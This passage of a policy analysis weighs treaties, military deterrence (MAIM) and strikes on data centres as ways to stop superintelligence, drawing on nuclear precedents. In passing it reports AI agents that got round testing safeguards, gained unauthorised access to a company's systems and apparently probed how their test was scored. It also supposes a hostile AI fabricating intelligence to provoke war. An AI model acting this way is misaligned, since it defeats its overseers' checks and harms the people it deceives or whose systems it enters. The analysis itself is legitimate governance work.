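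Some prominent scientists also reject the premise. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". He called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that, in LeCun's view, language is only a small part of intelligence, so superintelligence is a long way off and will not come from language models.

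AI agents have since broken into a real company's systems during a test, so AI can evidently behave dangerously before it can learn as a cat does. LeCun's claim about superintelligence itself is harder to test. If he is right, a law against superintelligence alone would impose almost no burden for years, because nobody could break it. His objection is much stronger against MIRI's draft, which would stop the training of ordinary frontier models now to prevent a system that may be decades away.

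### What earlier agreements needed

Supporters of a treaty often cite past successes and sometimes overstate them. Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol within two years, but it did not reach universal membership until 2009. The table compares several agreements by what preceded them and what alternatives governments had to what they gave up.

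| Agreement | Disaster or scare beforehand | What states could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | Radioactive fallout, Cuban missile crisis | Underground tests |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | None | Nuclear weapons |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Discovery of the ozone hole | New chemicals |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Gas attacks in the Iran–Iraq war | Other weapons |
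| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | None | Other weapons |

A disaster makes governments more likely to restrict a technology, but they can act without one. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies had used them on any scale, and both the United States and China later joined the ban. A committee proposed Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, as Lord Hunt reminded the House of Lords.

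Governments also acted without complete scientific agreement, signing the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. But the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was already well established, and no serious group of chemists thought the chemicals might save humanity. AI researchers disagree about how large the danger is and how soon it might arrive.

Industry can speed up an agreement when it has something to gain. American chemical companies helped negotiators design inspections for the chemical weapons ban, partly to protect their reputation and trade. The AI industry is divided. Sam Altman asked the Security Council for international cooperation, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation. Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in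 the midterm elections and that groups favouring safety did well.

Superintelligence differs from the cases in the table mainly because it has no full substitute. In each of those cases, governments gave up something they could replace or did not much want. The 1963 test ban exempted underground tests because the nuclear powers could not agree on inspections, and they went on developing weapons. Existing AI and specialised medical systems could replace some of what people hope to gain from superintelligence, but not military supremacy. A treaty would be easier to reach if leaders came to see superintelligence as unusable, as President Nixon came to see biological weapons before he renounced them in 1969.

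### The Hugging Face break-in as a trigger

The break-in of July 2026 visibly affected diplomacy. Aguirre reports that the UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned in September that safeguards were "unravelling" after the break-in. The Call for Control, published the same day as the warning, mentions AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The American and Chinese governments agreed on their incident channel within about ten weeks of the break-in. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the American and British bills with growing fears of systems escaping human control.

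Some of this activity predates the break-in. The Future of Life Institute's statement dates from October 2025, and the Lords debated a moratorium six months before the break-in. The governments that matter most kept their positions after the break-in. Trump made the "hoax" remark two months later, and the British government rejected a ban in September, much as it had avoided one in January.

One reason may be that people can interpret the incident in two ways. Campaigners see a company that lost control of its product, while a sceptic can see a security failure that better isolation would prevent. METR's investigation gives the sceptic some support, since it found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The attack also killed nobody. Most official responses, such as testing, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, treat it as an accident to manage. Even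 Aguirre, whose institute wants superintelligence prohibited, responded by asking for licensing, liability, market bans and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. A worse incident might persuade more leaders, but it could also fail to change policy or be too severe to recover from.

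After earlier scares, governments also agreed on ways to communicate before they agreed on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and on the partial test ban less than two months later. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents. A convention on reactor safety took until 1994, eight years after the accident, and it left enforcement to each country. If an agreement on AI safety also took eight years, counting from 2026, it would arrive in 2034.

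## Whether only military force could deter development

Governments have been slow to restrain AI by peaceful means, and some people conclude that only military force could stop superintelligence. This view often mixes four separate claims. The first and broadest is that every law ultimately rests on force, which Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts in his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. The second, which he and Nate Soares both hold, is that a state determined to defy a ban might yield only to force. The third comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to hold back only if rivals threaten to sabotage their AI projects. The fourth is that anyone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone must favour violence. Yudkowsky attributes this last claim to opponents of AI regulation and rejects it.

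### Lawful force and unlawful violence

Yudkowsky wrote the essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026. He begins with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that the state fines people who don't pay their taxes, jails those who don't pay the fine and shoots those who try to escape. Yudkowsky agrees that a ban on superintelligence would rest on force in the same way. But people can predict lawful force and avoid it. Under a ban, Altman would have nothing new to fear from the state as long as he did not build a superintelligence.

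Every law rests on force, even parking rules, so that fact proves little about whether a ban needs military force. Police and courts can close an illegal data centre at home without an air strike. But Yudkowsky's distinction depends on the law being clear, so a ban with a definition of superintelligence that nobody could apply would fail his own test. A reader commenting on the essay objects that states can be capricious too, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge.

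His case against violence by individuals is mainly that it would not work. If an attacker ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it had planned to buy. If a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later, and progress would continue. Stopping 5% of AI research would delay superintelligence slightly and save nobody. This argument applies even to someone who is sure that extinction is coming, because being sure does not make violence any more able to prevent it.

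Yudkowsky also says that non-violent movements are more likely to achieve their aims. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. These figures are only a rough guide for a campaign about technology. Most of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or win territory, and some groups may have turned to violence because their cause was already failing. Yudkowsky's main argument, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that even if the public approved of an attack on one company, the others would carry on.

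### Striking a rogue data centre

Yudkowsky argued for military enforcement in a March 2023 TIME article. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and for governments to track every AI chip sold. If a country that had not agreed to the halt built a large cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

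Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* presented Yudkowsky's proposal to attack data centres as a call to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky replies that a conventional missile would be enough, and he calls the taboo on using nuclear weapons first one of the great triumphs since the Second World War. His proposal was narrower than Vice reported but still drastic, because he would attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed country even if that country threatened to retaliate.

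In the essay's example, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. Yudkowsky would have diplomats explain that this terrifies the United States and China, and that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with its roughly 50 nuclear bombs, because that would end badly for the country. He wants governments to make the threat plain in advance, because wars have started when leaders misread vague warnings. By some accounts, Hitler misjudged Britain's commitment to Poland in 1939, and Saddam Hussein misjudged how other countries would respond to his invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

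On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a leader who did not believe in the danger would hesitate to defy a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia. This is plausible for most countries. But such a coalition could cut off nearly all of a holdout's trade and chip supply, so it would seldom need to bomb it.

Critics object that threats of military force would fail against a nuclear power. If China gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face air strikes on Silicon Valley, American leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands. They would probably speed up AI research and hide the data centres. A treaty with equal limits for everyone would be easier to accept than an ultimatum, but a nuclear power that had refused to sign might see little difference. Critics add that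 governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would also be willing to spend trillions on safety research and cut off a holdout's access to chips and the internet.

A strike could also rest on false evidence. A hostile AI might fabricate signs of a secret data centre to start a war between its opponents. American and British intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003 even without such deception.

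Whether a strike would save lives overall depends on probabilities and death tolls that nobody knows. If an attack on North Korea carried a 10% chance of a war that killed 5 million people, the expected loss would be 500,000 lives. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the strike would on average save more lives than it took if the data centre had more than about a 1 in 16,000 chance of causing extinction and the strike removed that chance. For an attack on China with a 10% chance of a war that killed a billion people, the threshold would be 1.25%. That threshold would double if the intelligence were right only half the time, and rise further if China could rebuild. This kind of reasoning is itself dangerous, because a government could use a small, unverifiable chance of extinction to justify almost any attack.

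Other critics agree with Yudkowsky about individual violence but think international law will fail too. North Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway, and the security assurances Ukraine received in 1994 did not protect it from Russia. These critics argue that neither superpower expected to win a nuclear war, whereas leaders may expect to win a race to superintelligence. They also fear that a weak treaty would stop the most careful developers and leave authoritarian governments to work in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

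The nuclear record is a little better than the critics suggest. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and did not test a bomb until 2006. A 21-year delay in developing superintelligence would be valuable if researchers used it to solve the safety problems. The critics' doubts about enforcement also apply to military threats, because nobody will believe that governments too timid to keep up sanctions would bomb a nuclear power.

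The same critics suggest that a state could avoid chip controls by training on tens of thousands of ordinary servers. If each server has a hundredth of an H100's speed, 10,000 of them equal 100 H100s and would take about 32 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, even if the slow connections between them caused no delay. This method becomes a serious threat only if better algorithms greatly reduce the computation required.

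### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, published a strategy with Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

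Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear forces. If the state lost control of the system, everyone could die. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to wreck the project before it was finished, whichever outcome they expected. A state that foresaw this would not attempt the project.

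| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, spoiling a training run, making chips fail |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

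Each side would make these steps known in advance, so that a cyberattack would not look like the start of a general war. States would build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, to help keep ordinary AI services from becoming targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and expect the standoff to provide more time rather than last for decades.

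They also think that a state could not easily protect its project. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Recent attacks support their view that ordinary sites are vulnerable. According to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026), Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and a third commercial data centre was hit in Bahrain. However, these were cloud sites in small states, and attacking a nuclear power's main training site would be much more serious.

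"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the very abilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger a pause. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper argues that even a treaty would not help, because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

This objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which provides for inspectors and allows force as a last resort. MAIM also needs inspections to become stable. The main difference between the two plans is that MIRI wants governments to agree on a ban first and then enforce it, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect mutual threats to push governments towards agreement.

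*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a country with a six-month lead would make five years' worth of progress before its rival reached the same starting point, which could make a small lead decisive.

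### Why sabotage might not deter

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney point out that the launch of a nuclear missile is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. If China threatened to act when American AI became too capable, the United States could keep taking steps that were each too small to justify an attack. They also doubt that the threat is credible, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore rather risk American domination than sabotage an American project. Another strategy they mention is for the United States to harden its data centres and threaten massive retaliation against any saboteur. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits.

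Rivals would also have to know how far the other side's AI had advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because a better algorithm can matter as much. American officials had watched Chinese AI for years, yet DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. A state might miss a real bid for superintelligence, or mistake a harmless cloud service for one and attack it.

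False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies notice 80% of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10% of years without one. Real bids would then cause an alarm in 4% of years and harmless activity in 9.5%, so about 70% of alarms would be false. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to do so.

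Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it has little to lose by going ahead. If success is worth 100, the project costs 20, and sabotage succeeds with probability p, going ahead has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 20, so the state holds back only if p is above 80%. If the project costs only 5 more than the AI work the state would do anyway, p has to exceed 95%, and few saboteurs could be that confident of success.

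The comparison with nuclear deterrence breaks down in another way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a nuclear first strike must promise before it becomes worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of acting. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize exceeds 122. At a 10% chance, the prize must exceed 9,100. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make it safe to wait. In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting offers no safety because the loser cannot retaliate and shares in the disaster if the winner loses control.

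Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such threats only to slow AI progress. They also worry about accidents, since someone in any such standoff may not understand the threat. Each state would need its own advanced AI to police its rivals, and the pressure to build it could make dangerous systems more likely. However, they note that an unrestrained race could also end in war, and that deterrence might give researchers more time to work on safety.

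### The September 2025 reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself, since states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They see sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the aggressive act.

Defenders of MAIM also say that critics judge it by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. It therefore doesn't matter whether a state's weapons would survive a first strike, or whether the victim of sabotage could identify the saboteur. This is a good answer to the objection about retaliation, but it makes timing even more important. Sabotage fails if it comes a month too late, while the threat of nuclear retaliation can deter an attack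 even though the retaliation would come afterward.

Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as a red line and argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has brought down its power grid with a cyberattack. David Abecassis of MIRI had objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections.

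Recursive self-improvement is a less useful red line than it sounds, because a company could stay within the limit by having employees approve plans written by AI. A rival could not tell from outside whether the employees had exercised any real judgment. The British draft law's ban on automated AI research has the same weakness.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and colleagues that MAIM would be useful even if a rival kept racing. They say the rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to talk would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but in making it they concede a good deal about deterrence, because a rival that keeps racing has not been deterred.

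### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nobody has tried to deter superintelligence by force, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear facilities. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when states targeted facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Their statistical analysis found that the main factors making this more likely were a history of violent conflict, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and opposed foreign policies. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back.

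This gives some support to MAIM, since it suggests that states will accept serious consequences to stop a threatening technology. All three factors also apply to the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea. But the study covers attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered attacking the Chinese programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and could now respond to an attack with hundreds of warheads.

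Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom* (2011), found that the effects of military attacks on nuclear proliferation varied. The most disputed case is Israel's June 1981 air raid on Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad. Admirers believe the raid kept Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, and in 1991 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, thanked the pilots for making the Gulf War easier.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme. She found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed, and forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted the programme. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, but the raid clearly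 did not persuade Saddam Hussein to give up.

A Belfer Center brief on the raid warns against treating all such attacks alike. Bombing one suspicious research reactor is different from bombing a country that is mastering every step from uranium to fuel. The equivalent difference in AI would be between a state that has imported one large cluster and one that makes its own chips.

Syria is the best example in favor of force. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there that North Korea had helped build, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. Syria depended on foreign help for the project, much as most countries would depend on imported chips to develop advanced AI.

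### The Iran deal and the strikes

Iran's nuclear program has faced sabotage, a negotiated agreement and air strikes, which allows a rough comparison of the three. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues give as a model of covert sabotage, broke about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept expanding the program.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,000 and its enriched uranium from about 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms. The time it needed to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year, and inspectors monitored the programme closely. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. In April 2021, days after an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant that Iran blamed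 on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with its largest conventional bombs. An early US military intelligence assessment found that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

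At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, with aims that went beyond its nuclear programme. Iran's response included the drone attacks on data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guard was still threatening American sites in May, according to X-Risk Daily.

| Measure | Effect on the nuclear programme | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Raid on Iraq, 1981 | Slower technical route | A secret weapons programme |
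| Raid on Syria, 2007 | Reactor destroyed | Syria did not rebuild |
| Stuxnet in Iran, about 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges broken | Iran expanded enrichment |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Time to a bomb's worth of material rose to about a year | The United States left in 2018 |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025 | Estimated delay of a few months to two years | Inspectors lost track of uranium; another war in 2026 |

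The 2015 nuclear deal delayed Iran's program by about as long as the middle estimates for the 2025 strikes, without a war and with inspectors in place. Critics object that it let Iran keep much of its technology and that some limits would have expired after 10 or 15 years. Military pressure may also have helped to produce the deal, since Israel had threatened to bomb Iran and American presidents had said that force remained an option. The 2025 strikes later led to the inspectors' removal.

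Losing the inspectors would be worse in the case of AI. A country that had been attacked could divide its remaining chips among small hidden sites, much as Iraq moved to a secret nuclear programme after its reactor was bombed in 1981. Bombs would not destroy what its researchers had learned, or copies of a model's weights stored elsewhere. A strike would cause a long delay only if the country could not replace its chips, so even military action would depend on export controls.

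### Force in the draft treaty

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty allows any member to take "Protective Actions" to prevent a state or group from building superintelligence, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to or is about to. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military means. Members may take them against other members and non-members, but MIRI notes that the treaty does not oblige anyone to enforce the ban on non-members.

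Except in emergencies, coalition members must try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before attacking. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change another country's government. It must also publish a statement of its targets and the conditions for stopping, and end the operation once the coalition confirms that the threat is over.

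Other parts of the draft make a strike easier. Scher and colleagues point out that gathering chips in a few declared places lets other states disable them quickly if a member breaks the agreement, and they expect this to discourage violations. Hendrycks and colleagues want the same mutual vulnerability, but under the draft both superpowers would have accepted it in a treaty.

The safeguards have a serious gap because a member can attack without the Executive Council's permission. The council only reviews afterwards whether the attack was justified, and the United States and China can each veto its findings. Requiring both countries to approve any attack in advance would prevent many mistakes, but it would also rule out force against either of them.

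### Whether strikes on non-members would be legal

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence, which the Charter grants "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. Training an AI model is not an attack in the ordinary sense, and an accuser might not know whether superintelligence was weeks or years away.

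The Osirak raid is an awkward precedent. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the UN Charter. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for such enforcement. The strike is a precedent in practice, but it does not establish that such enforcement is legal.

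A treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never joined it, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with the Charter. Two members therefore could not make it legal to bomb a country outside the treaty just by agreeing to allow it. A member that had accepted Article XII would have weaker grounds to object, though lawyers would still dispute whether a state can consent to an attack in advance.

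The Security Council could provide a sounder basis by declaring attempts to build superintelligence a threat to peace, forbidding them everywhere and authorising force against a state that persisted. In 2004 it required all countries, including those that had not signed the relevant treaties, to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of private groups. But all five permanent members have a veto, and none would let the council authorise an attack on itself.

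### Where force would add deterrence

| Builder | What a military threat would add | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Company in a country that enforces the ban | Nothing, because police can close the site | None, if nobody uses it |
| Small state with a large, visible data centre | Some deterrence, if it cannot replace its chips | An attack on false evidence |
| Small nuclear power, such as North Korea | Some, if the United States and China act together | Nuclear retaliation |
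| Secret project with a few chips | Almost nothing, because nobody knows where to strike | Attacks on the wrong site |
| United States or China | Little, because rivals may not dare to act | War between great powers |

Force is most useful against a small state that has already obtained thousands of chips and expelled the inspectors. Sanctions would be too slow, because the state could finish a large training run within weeks. A credible threat to destroy the training site would lower the project's chance of success, and an embargo would keep the state from starting again. Few states could get that far if the coalition controlled the supply of chips properly, so force would mostly make up for an earlier failure to control it.

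North Korea would be harder to threaten. If the United States acted alone, China might defend its ally or at least help it rebuild. If both made the threat, North Korea would have nobody to help it, and its leaders have so far shown that they want to survive. North Korea could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is a strong reason to stop the chips from reaching it.

Military threats between the United States and China mainly increase the risk of war. Each can already damage the other's data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that both will consider doing so whatever anyone recommends. Private talks about which projects would alarm the other side could therefore prevent mistakes. Public ultimatums would make backing down humiliating, and neither government could be confident that an attack would succeed or stay limited.

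Warning leaders about superintelligence could make an attack more likely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash study when such a race might lead to war. According to Import AI's summary, their answer depends largely on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. A president who takes the danger seriously has more reason to accept a ban, but also to bomb a rival that refuses one. Campaigners who spread the warning without offering a workable agreement could therefore increase the risk of war.

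Some analysts at RAND are looking for ways to reduce that temptation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become resilient enough that it would not have to panic if a rival reached AGI first. Better defences would give each side less reason to attack out of fear of domination, but they might not protect anyone from a superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control.
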